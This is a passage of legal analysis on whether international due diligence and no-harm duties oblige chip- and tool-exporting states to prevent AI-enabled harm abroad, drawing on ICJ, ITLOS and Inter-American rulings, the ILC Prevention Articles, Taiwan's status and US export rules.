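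The Court did not require proof that Belgrade could have succeeded. It reasoned that even if one state's efforts would have been insufficient, the combined efforts of several might have worked. V would want to use this point, since N and T are each likely to say that B would have found its chips elsewhere.

However, the Court confined its reasoning to the Genocide Convention and left open whether states have any general obligation to prevent others from violating basic rules of international law. Its wide reading also makes particular sense for genocide, because the parties to the Convention promised to prevent it without limiting that promise to their own territory. The duty to prevent transboundary harm, by contrast, developed from a state's authority over its own territory.

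The 2025 climate opinion's test for a breach, whether the state failed to take the measures within its power, closely follows the 2007 judgment. But when the Court described whose activities a state must regulate, it kept the traditional words "jurisdiction or control" and did not mention capacity to influence. The opinion is therefore evidence that the Genocide Convention's standard of care applies outside the Convention, and some evidence that the capacity-to-influence test does not.

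This could change. Oyarzábal told the ILC in July 2026 that the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers, had adopted a resolution in 2025 that discusses due diligence and sovereignty without mentioning territory or borders. He also cited decisions by the Inter-American and African human rights courts that loosened the territorial link. These are signs of a trend among experts and regional courts, but governments have not yet endorsed it for hazardous exports.

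Even if the 2007 reasoning extended to AI, N might have little influence over the people likely to commit the crime, which is the kind of influence the judges asked about. Belgrade knew the commanders and helped to finance their army, whereas N's officials have probably never heard of the attacker. T could have a little more influence if its manufacturer still supplies the firm in B, because T could threaten to stop the next delivery.

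V would not need to extend any existing rule if the people in B were preparing a genocide and meant to use the model to select their victims. Every party to the Genocide Convention would already have a duty to use what influence it had to prevent the genocide, so N and T would have to consider their exports whether or not the no-harm rule covered them.

### Whether states accept a duty to control exports

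V's most serious problem is its last premise. Several governments control exports of chips and chipmaking tools, which gives V some support from state practice, but they have not given legal reasons for these controls.

The United States justified its 2022 controls on grounds of national security and foreign policy, above all China's military modernisation. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2023 that it wanted to keep Dutch technology out of unwanted military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve the country's technological lead. Japan's trade minister came closest to describing a duty when he said that year that a technological nation has a responsibility to contribute to international peace and stability. He did not mention a legal obligation to states that AI might harm.

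The way governments relax their controls is just as informative. When the American government approved shipments of advanced chips for Chinese companies, it treated the decision as a matter of national policy. If it had believed it owed other countries a duty of care, it would probably have tried to explain how the approvals complied with that duty.

States have also created export duties for other goods when they wanted them, but no comparable treaty or resolution covers AI chips. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It requires every UN member to have effective export controls, including controls on end users. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its parties to supply certain nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the resulting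 nuclear material. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids a party to authorise an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain other crimes.

Resolution 1540 might cover a few chip sales indirectly, because it also requires controls on "related materials", which it defines to include equipment on national control lists that people could use to design biological weapons. Some countries list advanced AI chips, and a model trained on them might help to design a pathogen. But this reading would make almost any powerful computer on a control list count as weapons-related material, which the Council can hardly have intended in 2004. It would also not help V, whose hospitals suffered a cyberattack, not a biological one.

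V's best reply is that states do not have to accept a general duty again for each new use, as supporters of a duty in cyberspace argue. Treaties on particular exports also do not show that customary law does not cover other exports, since the climate treaties and the customary duty apply side by side.

This reply is unconvincing because V wants a court to extend the duty to new states, as well as to a new kind of harm. In the climate case, every state had emissions of its own to regulate, while N may have no dangerous AI activity on its territory. Some governments have resisted such an extension. Norway told the European Court of Human Rights that state practice did not support a duty to ban fossil fuel exports, and that nothing in international climate law makes one state responsible for emissions from another's territory. Other exporters of raw materials and industrial goods have an interest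 in agreeing with Norway.

The evidence does not yet show that states accept a general duty to control chip exports for the benefit of third countries. For V's claim to succeed, a court would have to extend the existing duty, and a cautious court could reasonably leave that to governments.

### Steel, electricity and possible limits

A court would also worry about which other exports its ruling would cover. Nobody could have trained the model in B without steel and electricity for the data centre, and B may import both. If contributing to the risk is enough, the states that export them owe V the same duty as T does. The ILC set its threshold of risk partly to leave ordinary activities alone, and a rule that covered all of B's suppliers would defeat that purpose.

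V might propose limiting the duty to exports that could contribute to extremely severe harm. This would not solve the problem, because the severity of a harm does not distinguish among the things that contributed to it. If the attack on the hospitals is a catastrophe, the electricity contributed to it just as the chips did.

Specificity is a better way to separate chips from steel. Manufacturers design AI chips for training and running large models, while a steel beam can be used in almost anything. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly refers to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing nuclear material. But AI chips are not designed for attacks, and most of their uses are as harmless as those of steel. A limit based on specificity would also give N a weaker duty than T, even though N has more control over the supply chain, because N's machines can make many kinds of chips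 while T's chips are fairly specific to AI.

Concentration of supply would reverse that result. Many countries sell steel, but a government whose firm is the only maker of a machine can stop a buyer from getting it. This resembles the capacity to influence that mattered in the Bosnian case. But N's duty would then depend on the market, and N could lose it without changing anything it does once a firm in another country learned to build the machine. The 2025 climate opinion also treats a state's capabilities as relevant to how much care it owes, not whether it owes any. Concentration is probably better treated the same way.

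A court could combine specificity and concentration into a test that covers AI chips but not steel or electricity. This would be sensible policy, but no treaty or judgment contains such a test, and a government could fairly object that the court had invented it for this case.

A limit based on knowledge has more support in existing law. Under the Basel Convention, the exporting state must stop a shipment of waste when it has reason to believe the waste will not be managed in an environmentally sound manner, and the Arms Trade Treaty's ban also depends on what the exporting government knows. Such a limit would still cover some steel exports, as it should. In April 1990 British customs officers at the port of Teesside seized large steel tubes that were sections of a giant gun, though the export papers described them as parts for a petrochemical plant in Iraq. Britain acted under its own laws,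 but few people would think it unreasonable to expect a government to stop such a shipment once it knew what the tubes were.

For chips, this would mean that T could owe V a duty over the firm in B if T's officials had credible information about the firm's plans. N would be less likely to owe one, because it may have licensed the machine years before the manufacturer in T took the order, and before the firm in B existed.

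## Which governments have jurisdiction or control over a sale

T's officials can act on what they know about the firm in B only if they have the power to stop the sale. With a real chip, several governments usually have that power. Under the Prevention Articles (the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries*, 2001), a state can owe the duty to prevent harm if the activity takes place in its territory, otherwise under its jurisdiction, or under its control.

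### The three grounds

Territory is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. A state must take care over hazardous activities inside its borders, whoever owns the business. Jurisdiction also covers activities elsewhere that international law authorises the state to regulate. The usual example is a ship on the high seas, which is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. Within limits, a state may also regulate its own companies abroad. Control means governing a place without a legal right to do so, as South Africa did in Namibia.

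In a June 2001 draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission explained that it had mentioned territory because of concerns about how far a state may regulate activities abroad. The final version omits this explanation, but those limits are still uncertain, and the uncertainty affects much of American export law.

Suppose Nvidia's engineers design a chip in California. A TSMC plant in Taiwan manufactures it with Dutch and American machines and joins it to South Korean memory. A dealer in Singapore buys the chip, and TSMC ships it straight to a data centre in Malaysia.

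The United States has territorial jurisdiction over the design work, South Korea over the memory, Taiwan over the manufacture and export of the chip, and Malaysia over the data centre. The Netherlands had territorial jurisdiction when ASML built and shipped the lithography machine. Singapore has jurisdiction over the dealer even though the chip never passes through Singapore. The United States can also regulate Nvidia as an American company, and it may claim authority over the chip itself because the Taiwanese plant uses American machines.

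### Taiwan and the Namibia opinion

In V's scenario, nobody disputes that T is a state. The real Taiwan has an elected government, an army and its own export licensing office, but only about a dozen states recognise it. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and the UN has since treated Taiwan as part of China. Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, so in practice Taiwan cannot sue or be sued there.

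A duty can exist without a court to enforce it, however. Four months before the UN vote, the International Court of Justice (1971) advised that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia, which it had governed under a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly had ended the mandate in 1966, and the Security Council had declared South Africa's continued presence illegal in 1970. The court added that losing title to the territory did not release South Africa from its obligations towards other states. A state is liable for acts that affect other states because it has "physical control of a territory", whether or not it has a legal right to be there.

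Without this principle, a government could escape its duties by staying in territory it had no right to occupy, and neighbouring states would have nobody to hold responsible. The same reasoning suggests that the government in Taipei owes whatever care the law requires over TSMC's exports, because it controls the island where TSMC makes the chips. But South Africa was undoubtedly a state, so the judges did not have to decide whether an authority that most governments refuse to recognise as a state can owe the same obligations.

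Lawyers disagree about whether Taiwan is a state. On the most widely held view, statehood depends on facts such as a population, a territory and an effective, independent government, and recognition only acknowledges those facts. If Taiwan meets this test, customary law binds it as it binds Japan. James Crawford, later a judge at the ICJ, held this view but concluded that Taiwan was not a state, partly because it had never unequivocally claimed to be separate from China.

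An older theory is that recognition itself creates a state. Taiwan would then owe nothing under customary law to governments that do not recognise it. Oddly, V would lose its legal protection against harm from Taiwan by following the same recognition policy as most of the world.

Other lawyers avoid the question of statehood by arguing that any authority in stable control of a territory has the basic duties that come with governing it, including the duty not to let the territory become a source of harm to others. Taiwan's membership of the World Trade Organization gives this view some support. Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a category that does not require statehood, and has since brought disputes against other members. But Taiwan chose to accept its WTO obligations, whereas customary law would bind it without its consent. Taiwan could also object that it has no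 seat in the UN bodies where governments debate the law. That is a fair complaint, but new states are in a similar position, since customary rules that formed before they existed bind them too.

V could complain to Taipei without recognising it. Britain never recognised the government of Federico Tinoco, who seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, but it later brought claims based on that government's dealings with British companies. In 1923 the arbitrator, the American chief justice William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco had actually governed the country and that Britain's refusal to recognise his government did not bar the claims. The award shows that a government can refuse recognition and still insist on legal obligations, but it does not settle Taiwan's status, because Costa Rica was a state whoever governed it.

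### What Beijing's claim would imply

The Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction under the Prevention Articles. If Taiwan is Chinese territory, as Beijing maintains, China would therefore seem to owe the duty to prevent harm from Taiwan's exports, even though it has no means of stopping them.

Under the June 2001 draft, if a state could show that another state had "effectively ousted" it from exercising its jurisdiction, the state in control would owe the duty instead. But this passage concerned short interventions by a foreign state, and the Commission dropped it from the final commentary. It also fits Taiwan badly, because the People's Republic has never governed the island and so has not been ousted from it.

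The Namibia opinion leads to a similar result more directly. Under that opinion, legal title to territory is not a basis for liability without physical control, so the duty over TSMC's exports falls on Taipei even if Beijing is right that it has sovereignty over Taiwan. A government that accepts Beijing's claim can therefore still expect Taipei to take care over those exports.

Beijing might still have a small duty. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Moldova still had to take whatever diplomatic, economic and legal steps were in its power to protect people in Transnistria, a region it had lost to separatists backed by Russia. The decision concerned human rights under a treaty that does not bind China. If the same idea applied to the duty to prevent, Beijing would have to do very little, perhaps only warn V if Chinese officials learned of a planned attack.

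### The American foreign direct product rule

Governments normally license goods that leave their own territory. The American foreign direct product rule also covers some goods that have never been in the United States. Suppose TSMC makes an advanced AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, with no American parts. Whether TSMC needs an American licence depends on three conditions:

1. **How TSMC made the chip.** The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology. It also applies if the plant used a major piece of equipment that is itself the direct product of such technology. A single American etching machine on the production line may be enough.
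2. **What the chip can do.** For AI, the rule covers chips above performance levels that the American government has set.
3. **Where the chip is going.** The rule covers particular destinations, including China, and some buyers elsewhere whose headquarters are in those countries.

If all three conditions hold, American export law applies to the chip, and TSMC needs a licence from the US Commerce Department before shipping it from Taiwan to China. American firms sell so much of the world's etching and deposition equipment that nearly every advanced plant meets the first condition.

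In 2020 the American government extended the rule to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. In response, TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei in May and stopped shipping to it in September.

Foreign governments have not always accepted this kind of authority. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin gave the United States no jurisdiction over companies abroad. A Dutch court ordered a Dutch company with an American parent to deliver its goods despite the ban, and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. TSMC's compliance in 2020 does not show that the American claim is now lawful, because a chipmaker can hardly stay in business without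 American machines.

### Whether the power to stop a sale brings a duty

V could argue that the United States must use this power with care. If international law allows the United States to license a sale from Taiwan, the sale falls under American jurisdiction, and the duty to prevent harm applies to it. It would also be inconsistent for the American government to require TSMC to get its permission for a shipment and then deny any responsibility for that shipment when V complains.

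V might also argue, though weakly, that the duty applies even if the American claim goes too far, because control covers power that a state exercises without a legal right. The Commission had invasions and occupations in mind, and American officials have no physical control over a plant in Taiwan. They can only threaten TSMC with fines and the loss of its suppliers.

The American government would reply that it may choose whether to use a power under its own law. No state has to apply its export law to foreign factories. If doing so created obligations to third countries, a government that tried to control dangerous sales would be worse off legally than one that ignored them, and it might respond by narrowing its rules. The American government could also point out that the territorial state prevails when jurisdictions compete, and that the territorial government here is Taiwan's.

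The argument about competing jurisdictions is not very persuasive, because TSMC can comply with both Taiwan's and the United States' licence requirements. Either government can refuse the sale. The requirements would conflict only if Taiwan ordered a delivery that the United States had forbidden.

The concern about incentives is more serious. A court could address it by limiting the American duty to sales for which the United States actually requires a licence. American officials would then have to review licence applications carefully, but their government would not have to require licences for more products or countries. This would fit the settled principle that a state is responsible for its officials' decisions. However, no court has adopted this approach, and it still depends on the disputed claim that American technology is a lawful basis for jurisdiction.

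### Plants in Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC also manufactures outside Taiwan. An American subsidiary runs its plant in Arizona, which began volume production in late 2024. A Japanese company runs the plant in Kumamoto, which began production at about the same time and makes less advanced chips, many of them for cars and cameras. TSMC owns most of that company, and Sony, Denso and Toyota hold smaller stakes.

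The United States and Japan are the territorial states for these plants. A chip shipped from Arizona to a foreign customer is an ordinary American export, so the United States does not need the foreign direct product rule to control it. But if a wafer goes from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, Taiwan is the territorial state when the finished chip leaves for its buyer.

Taiwan's duty is less clear for a chip that never returns to the island. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ linked a company's nationality to the state under whose laws it was formed and where it has its registered office. By that test, TSMC's subsidiaries in Arizona and Kumamoto are American and Japanese, and only TSMC itself is Taiwanese. Taiwan's government does review TSMC's large foreign investments and limit how advanced the technology it takes abroad can be. Taiwan's jurisdiction is therefore clear when TSMC sends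 its know-how to Arizona, but doubtful when the Arizona subsidiary later sells a chip.

### Looser links to territory

Some recent human rights decisions give less weight to where a company or a victim is. Human rights courts normally ask whether a state had effective control over a person or a foreign territory. In a 2017 advisory opinion requested by Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered cross-border pollution and asked instead whether the state had effective control over the activity that caused the damage. If it did, and the activity caused a violation of someone's rights abroad, that person is under the state's jurisdiction. *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, concludes that the Court essentially redefined the test.

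On this approach, patients in V would not lose their claim against T merely because they live in V. V would still have to show that T controlled the activity that caused the harm. T controls the manufacture and export of the chips, but the training takes place in B. The Court also warned that jurisdiction beyond a state's territory is exceptional and that judges should interpret it narrowly.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further on climate change in 2025. According to ELAW, an alliance of environmental lawyers, the Court extended jurisdiction to a state that "contributed to the production of the damage", if there is a causal link. An exporting state fits that description better than it fits the 2017 test. The opinion's official summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), also calls for state action on companies "domiciled or operating in their territory". Applied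 to chips, this would cover both the state where a manufacturer has its legal home and the state where its plant is.

None of this binds the main chip exporters. The United States is the only one in the Americas, and it has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Court was interpreting. But the Court said that all members of the Organization of American States, including the United States, should take its 2025 interpretation into account.

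Oyarzábal cited to the ILC a resolution of the Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International), *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). It likewise requires states to exercise due diligence over "all activities under their jurisdiction or control", including those of private operators.

The resolution leaves out territory, but this is less of a departure than it seems. Governments had already used the words "jurisdiction or control" at Stockholm in 1972. The resolution also protects only the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, where damage is in no state's territory, so it would not cover V's hospitals. Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, an interim report that preceded the resolution, found little concrete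 state practice on areas beyond national jurisdiction. V could use the resolution to show that the duty does not always depend on territory, but not to show that it extends to foreign factories or data centres.

### Several duties at once

If the no-harm rule covers chip exports at all, more than one government can owe the duty for the same shipment. The International Law Commission's rule is that states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply. This would apply to a shipment from Taiwan that also needs an American licence, provided that international law permits the United States to require one. Any duty owed by the Netherlands would concern an earlier activity, the export of the lithography machine used to make the chips.

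Each government is responsible for what it knew and did. Suppose Taiwanese officials check the firm in B thoroughly and find nothing wrong. American intelligence has evidence that the firm is planning attacks on hospitals, but the Commerce Department approves the sale without asking anyone. The United States could then be in breach while Taiwan is not. If the Taiwanese officials had approved the sale without any checks because Washington had already approved it, Taiwan could be in breach as well. An exporting government cannot excuse its own carelessness by pointing to another government's, just as Albania could not excuse its failure to warn the British ships by showing that somebody else had laid the mines.

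## What due diligence requires of a state towards private firms

If V persuades a court that the duty to prevent covers chip exports and that T had jurisdiction over the sale, the court must decide how much care T owed. Judges have said a good deal about how governments should supervise private companies, and the closest model comes from seabed mining.

### The seabed opinion of 2011

No state owns the deep seabed beyond national waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may explore for metals there only if a state party to the convention sponsors it and it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 inhabitants, had agreed to sponsor such a company and worried that it could not afford the damages if something went wrong. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the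 International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsoring states owe. The Chamber answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011).

The convention gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow the rules. The judges read this as an obligation of conduct, which requires the state to use adequate means and "do the utmost" to make the contractor comply, but not to guarantee compliance. They explained that treaties often use the word "ensure" when it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to excuse the state merely because private conduct is not its own.

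In *Due Diligence in International Law*, the legal scholar Samantha Besson (2023) sees the main achievement of due diligence as making a community responsible for its own negligence in dealing with its members, without making it responsible for everything they do.

A sponsoring state must pass laws and take administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance within its legal system. It can choose the measures, provided the choice is reasonable and not arbitrary. ITLOS also said that the contractor's obligations must be enforceable, that the measures must remain in force as long as the contract does, and that the state should keep them under review. A private agreement between the state and the company is not enough, because outsiders could not rely on it and might never see it. By the same reasoning, N could not meet the standard with a confidential promise from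 its toolmaker to screen customers.

A state that has taken these measures is not liable if the contractor breaks the rules anyway and causes damage. Several governments had argued that the sponsor should at least pay whatever a bankrupt contractor could not. The judges found no basis for this in the convention and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund instead. But they identified some duties the state must perform itself, such as applying precaution and making sure that pollution victims can claim compensation in its courts. Supervising the contractor diligently does not excuse a state that neglects these duties.

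Sponsorship resembles an export licence in that the company needs the state's approval and then works outside the state's territory. But a sponsoring state supervises the company that may do the damage, whereas neither N's toolmaker nor T's manufacturer trains the model in B. A sponsoring state also declares in a certificate that it assumes responsibility, which no exporting state has done for chips. A court could therefore use the opinion to judge how well N supervised its toolmaker, but it would need another authority to hold that N must also look into the toolmaker's customers.

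### The steps in the Prevention Articles

The Prevention Articles set out a more detailed procedure. Pemmaraju (2023), the ILC's former special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them. Taking note of the articles did not make them a treaty, so a step in them binds states only if it is also customary international law.

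Under the general duty in Article 3, the state of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm or, if it cannot prevent the harm entirely, to reduce the risk as far as possible. The International Law Commission expects the care of "a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to monitor dangerous activities. When a private company runs the activity, the state must create a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, but officials do not have to involve themselves in the company's operations.

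A state cannot excuse itself by saying that its own law was too weak. In the *Alabama* arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted care in proportion to the seriousness of the matter and the strength of the state. The arbitrators leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend inadequate laws. According to the International Law Commission, Switzerland accepted that it had failed to regulate the industry with due diligence after a 1986 fire at a warehouse of the Swiss chemical company Sandoz poisoned the Rhine. If T's export statute gave officials no power over AI chips, T would have to explain why it had not changed the statute.

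Article 6 requires the government's prior authorisation for any activity that the articles cover, and for any major change to one. This also applies to activities that began before the state accepted the rules, though the operator may get time to comply. If an operator breaks the terms of its permit, the state must respond, and may have to withdraw the permit.

Article 7 requires the government to base its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity could do in other countries. The company can write the assessment, but an authority must evaluate it on the government's behalf, and the government is responsible for the conclusions. For example, T could let its manufacturer report on the firm in B, but an authority in T would have to check the report before officials relied on it.

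Article 8 requires a state to notify the countries at risk, but a state that exports chips may have difficulty knowing which countries those are. The International Law Commission foresaw a version of this problem. If a state cannot identify every country at risk despite its efforts, it must notify the others once it learns who they are. The exporting state might not learn that V is at risk until the attack is already being planned.

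The states concerned must then consult under Article 9 if either of them asks. They must negotiate in good faith, but if the talks fail, the state of origin may still authorise the activity as long as it takes the interests of the state at risk into account. A state that was never notified and has demanded consultations under Article 11 can ask for the activity to be temporarily suspended during the consultations.

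The aim of the consultations is a fair balance of interests, and Article 10 suggests what to weigh:

- the degree of risk, and the means available to prevent or repair the harm;
- the value of the activity to the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the other state;
- the risk to the environment, and the possibility of restoring it;
- the willingness of each state to help pay for prevention;
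- the cost of prevention compared with what the activity can bear, and whether the operator could carry it out elsewhere or in another way;
- the standards that the state at risk applies to similar activities of its own.

The International Law Commission gave none of these factors priority. It cited a German court that took a similar approach in 1927, in a dispute between Baden and its neighbours Württemberg and Prussia over water that sinks into the bed of the upper Danube. The court wanted to compare the injury to one state with the advantage to the other. In a dispute over chips, N would stress the economic value of its industry, and V would stress the danger to its patients. The last factor could count against V if V lets anybody rent AI chips in its own data centres without a check.

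The state's duties continue after it grants permission. Under Article 12, the states concerned must exchange relevant information for as long as the activity continues, and sometimes afterwards, as in the Commission's example of a closed nuclear plant that has left waste behind. Applied to a sale, this would mean that if T learned a year after delivery that the firm in B had a new and suspicious owner, it should tell any state it knew to be at risk.

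Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets. Much of what officials know about advanced chips and their buyers could qualify. But the International Law Commission calls the exception narrow. A state that relies on it must still provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the harm that could follow. T could keep the chip's design and its intelligence sources secret and still warn V that a firm in B seemed to be preparing attacks on hospitals.

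### Nicaragua's dredging and Costa Rica's road

Two cases between Nicaragua and Costa Rica show what happens when a government omits a step that due diligence requires. The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but much of its southern bank is the border with Costa Rica. In October 2010 Nicaragua began dredging the river to make it easier to navigate. That December Costa Rica began building a road on its own side, planned to run 160 kilometres, 108 of them beside the river. Each government sued the other, and the judges decided the two cases together in December 2015.

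The ICJ's judgment in *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road* (2015) explains when an environmental impact assessment is compulsory. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must check whether the activity risks significant cross-border harm. If so, it must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the other state where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The Court had required assessments for industrial projects in *Pulp Mills*, and here it extended the requirement to any activity with such a risk. Each state still decides what an assessment should contain, provided it takes proper care.

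Costa Rica feared that the dredging would draw water away from its Colorado River and damage a protected wetland. But a 2006 Nicaraguan study had predicted no significant effect on the Colorado's flow, and experts for both governments later agreed. The ICJ concluded that the dredging carried no risk of significant harm. Nicaragua therefore did not have to make a full assessment and, as a result, did not have to notify Costa Rica.

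By contrast, the judges found that the road posed a risk of significant harm, based on the project's size, its position beside the river and the protected wetlands on both sides of the border. Costa Rica's lawyers told the judges that the government had made a preliminary assessment, but they produced no evidence of it.

Costa Rica also argued that its decree of February 2011, which declared an emergency in the border area, exempted the road from assessment. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 16 December 2015*, an exemption in domestic law could not remove the international obligation, and Costa Rica had not shown an emergency that justified building before doing an assessment. The several studies it produced between 2012 and 2015 came too late because they examined damage from stretches of road already built, whereas an assessment has to look at future risk before work starts.

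Nicaragua gained little from winning this point. The road contributed at most 2% of the sediment in the river, and Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. According to the ICJ's press release, *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), Costa Rica violated its obligation to assess the road but no substantive environmental obligation. The judges held that declaring the breach was sufficient satisfaction and awarded no compensation for it. Costa Rica must still assess any further work that carries a risk of significant harm.

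This kind of claim would be the easiest for V to prove, because N either has an assessment dated before the export or does not, and V would not have to show that a better assessment would have protected the hospitals. But the Court described the obligation as environmental and said it falls on the state "pursuing the activity". N would argue that a cyberattack on hospitals is not environmental harm and that B is the state pursuing the dangerous activity.

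Besson worries that international courts rely too much on procedure. Checking whether a government completed a list of steps helps judges avoid accusations of activism, but they may lose sight of whether the government acted reasonably. Exports carry this risk because T could produce a long assessment of every buyer and then approve them all. Still, V cannot see T's internal discussions, and a duty to keep written records at least creates evidence. The seabed judges' standard could also partly address the problem, because measures that exist only on paper are hardly "reasonably appropriate".

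### What raises or lowers the standard

The care a state owes depends on how risky the activity is and on current scientific knowledge. ITLOS called due diligence "a variable concept". Prospecting for seabed minerals is generally less risky than detailed exploration, and exploration is less risky than mining, so a state that sponsors mining must be stricter. Care that was adequate ten years ago may also be inadequate now because scientists have learned more.

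Besson distinguishes the minimum care that every state owes, based on the idea of good government, from further care that depends on the circumstances. She lists six factors that affect this further care: knowledge, capacity, control, probability, severity and vulnerability.

The more a government knows, or should know, about a buyer, the more care it owes. What it knows or should know also helps determine whether it has a duty at all.

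A state's capacity covers its money, staff, technical skill and logistics. A court would compare the means the state had with those it would have needed to prevent the harm, and with those the court could reasonably expect a state in that position to have.

Control over the source of the danger is the factor that most favours exporting states. A government usually has more control over a factory in its territory than over a national's business abroad, and Besson notes, drawing mainly on human rights law, that a state owes less care where its control is extraterritorial. N's control is therefore greatest before the lithography machine leaves, but it may continue after delivery. If the manufacturer in T depends on N's toolmaker for repairs and spare parts, N can still influence how the machine is used, and a court could expect N to keep paying attention.

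The probability and the severity of harm separately affect how much care a state must take. The International Law Commission says that ultrahazardous activities require much more care in designing policy and more vigour in enforcing it. Even an unlikely disaster can therefore justify close supervision.

The last factor is the vulnerability or special status of those at risk. Human rights courts expect more care where the potential victims are children, and diplomats have long had a right to special protection. Hospital patients are among the most vulnerable people. But this factor has developed mainly in human rights law, where officials often know whom they are supposed to protect. It would count for more against T if something in the buyer's file had indicated a risk to hospitals.

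With chips, these factors point in different directions. N has great technical capacity but little control over the eventual use. T has somewhat more control over the buyer, at least until delivery. B has the most control and may have the least expertise. A court would have to weigh the factors separately for each government.

Due diligence also cannot place a disproportionate burden on a state. Lack of resources can limit the duty, and so can other legal obligations, such as respect for fair procedure. Besson would have judges assess proportionality by asking whether a government can give good reasons for what it did and failed to do, rather than by calculating economic costs and benefits. This is less predictable than a formula, but it suits export control, where nobody has reliable figures for the chance of misuse. T could reasonably say that it does not investigate every customer of every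 customer, but it would have more trouble explaining why it had not investigated a new company with no known business that ordered 100,000 AI chips.

### "Stringent" due diligence

In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ called the standard of care for the climate "stringent". ITLOS had used the same word in its May 2024 climate opinion, and thought the standard could be even stricter for pollution that affects other states.

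According to the ICJ, due diligence requires states to adopt and enforce appropriate rules, including rules for private companies. States must also seek out scientific and technological information, take account of international standards, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. A state's capabilities and the need for precaution both affect what is required of it.

Most of these elements are familiar from the Prevention Articles and the seabed opinion, and they would apply to an ordinary standard too. Ridings complains that no court has said what "stringent" adds, which is a fair criticism. A government reading the opinion learns that it must be very careful about greenhouse gases, but not which measures would satisfy an ordinary standard and still fall short of a stringent one.

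The word "stringent" more likely describes the upper end of a variable standard of due diligence than a separate category with its own requirements. This reading fits the seabed judges' statement that care must be "more severe for the riskier activities", and the reasons the ICJ gave, which concerned the gravity of the threat and the strength of the science. If stringent due diligence is a separate category, V would have to show that AI belongs in it without knowing what would qualify it.

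On that reading, V could argue that a model capable of shutting down hospitals across a country also calls for stringent care. The severity of the harm supports that argument well, but the evidence is weaker because the risk from chip exports is far less certain than the risk from emissions. A court might reasonably demand stringent care for sales to a class of buyers with a record of misuse and ordinary care for other sales.

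### Rich states, small states and dominant firms

The International Law Commission expects more of a state with a strong economy, skilled people and developed institutions than of one without them. It still expects a poorer state to keep watch over hazardous activities in its territory, because that is a basic function of any government.

ITLOS was stricter about seabed mining. It held that all sponsoring states have the same duty to supervise contractors, although Nauru had hoped that developing countries might face a lighter burden. Otherwise a company from a rich country could set up a subsidiary in a poor one, acquire its nationality and sponsorship, and face weaker controls. The judges feared a spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", similar to the way some shipowners register their vessels wherever the rules are lightest. Nauru's company still signed an exploration contract with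 the Authority that July, and Nauru passed a seabed minerals law in 2015.

The fear that firms will move to countries with weaker controls applies more to chip dealers than to makers of chipmaking tools. A company that makes lithography machines depends on thousands of specialised suppliers and could not easily move, while a dealer in finished chips needs little more than an office and a bank account. If small states owed less care in supervising dealers, dealers would have a reason to register there.

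The judges did allow some variation in duties that refer to a state's capabilities, such as precaution. But they said the labels "developed" and "developing" are too crude even for these duties, which depend on the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the state in the relevant field. This helps V, because a small country can be among the world's most capable in one technology. N's own engineers designed its lithography machines, so N could hardly claim not to know what they can do.

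A licensing office with 20 officials can't match the expertise of a firm with tens of thousands of employees, and it may depend on that firm to explain its products. N might raise this difficulty in its defence, but it can require the company to disclose what it knows, hire independent experts and charge fees to pay for them. The International Law Commission expects operators to bear the cost of prevention as far as they are responsible for the operation, and governments to pay for adequate monitoring. It also expects states to seek help from international organisations where necessary.

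A small state's plea is more convincing when it concerns foreign buyers. T may have no intelligence officers in B and no right to inspect a data centre there. A court should not expect T to know what only a great power could find out, but it could expect T to question the buyer, ask B's government and friendly states for information, and delay the licence until it had answers.

T might also argue that it cannot afford to offend a manufacturer that provides a large part of its exports and tax revenue. But T still has the capacity to refuse the licence, although doing so would be expensive. The expense could matter in deciding whether a particular measure was proportionate, especially if V demanded a complete ban, but it would not excuse a failure to ask who the buyer was. A dominant firm also makes supervision easier in one respect, because T's officials have one exporter to watch instead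 of hundreds.

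## How present export licensing compares with the standard

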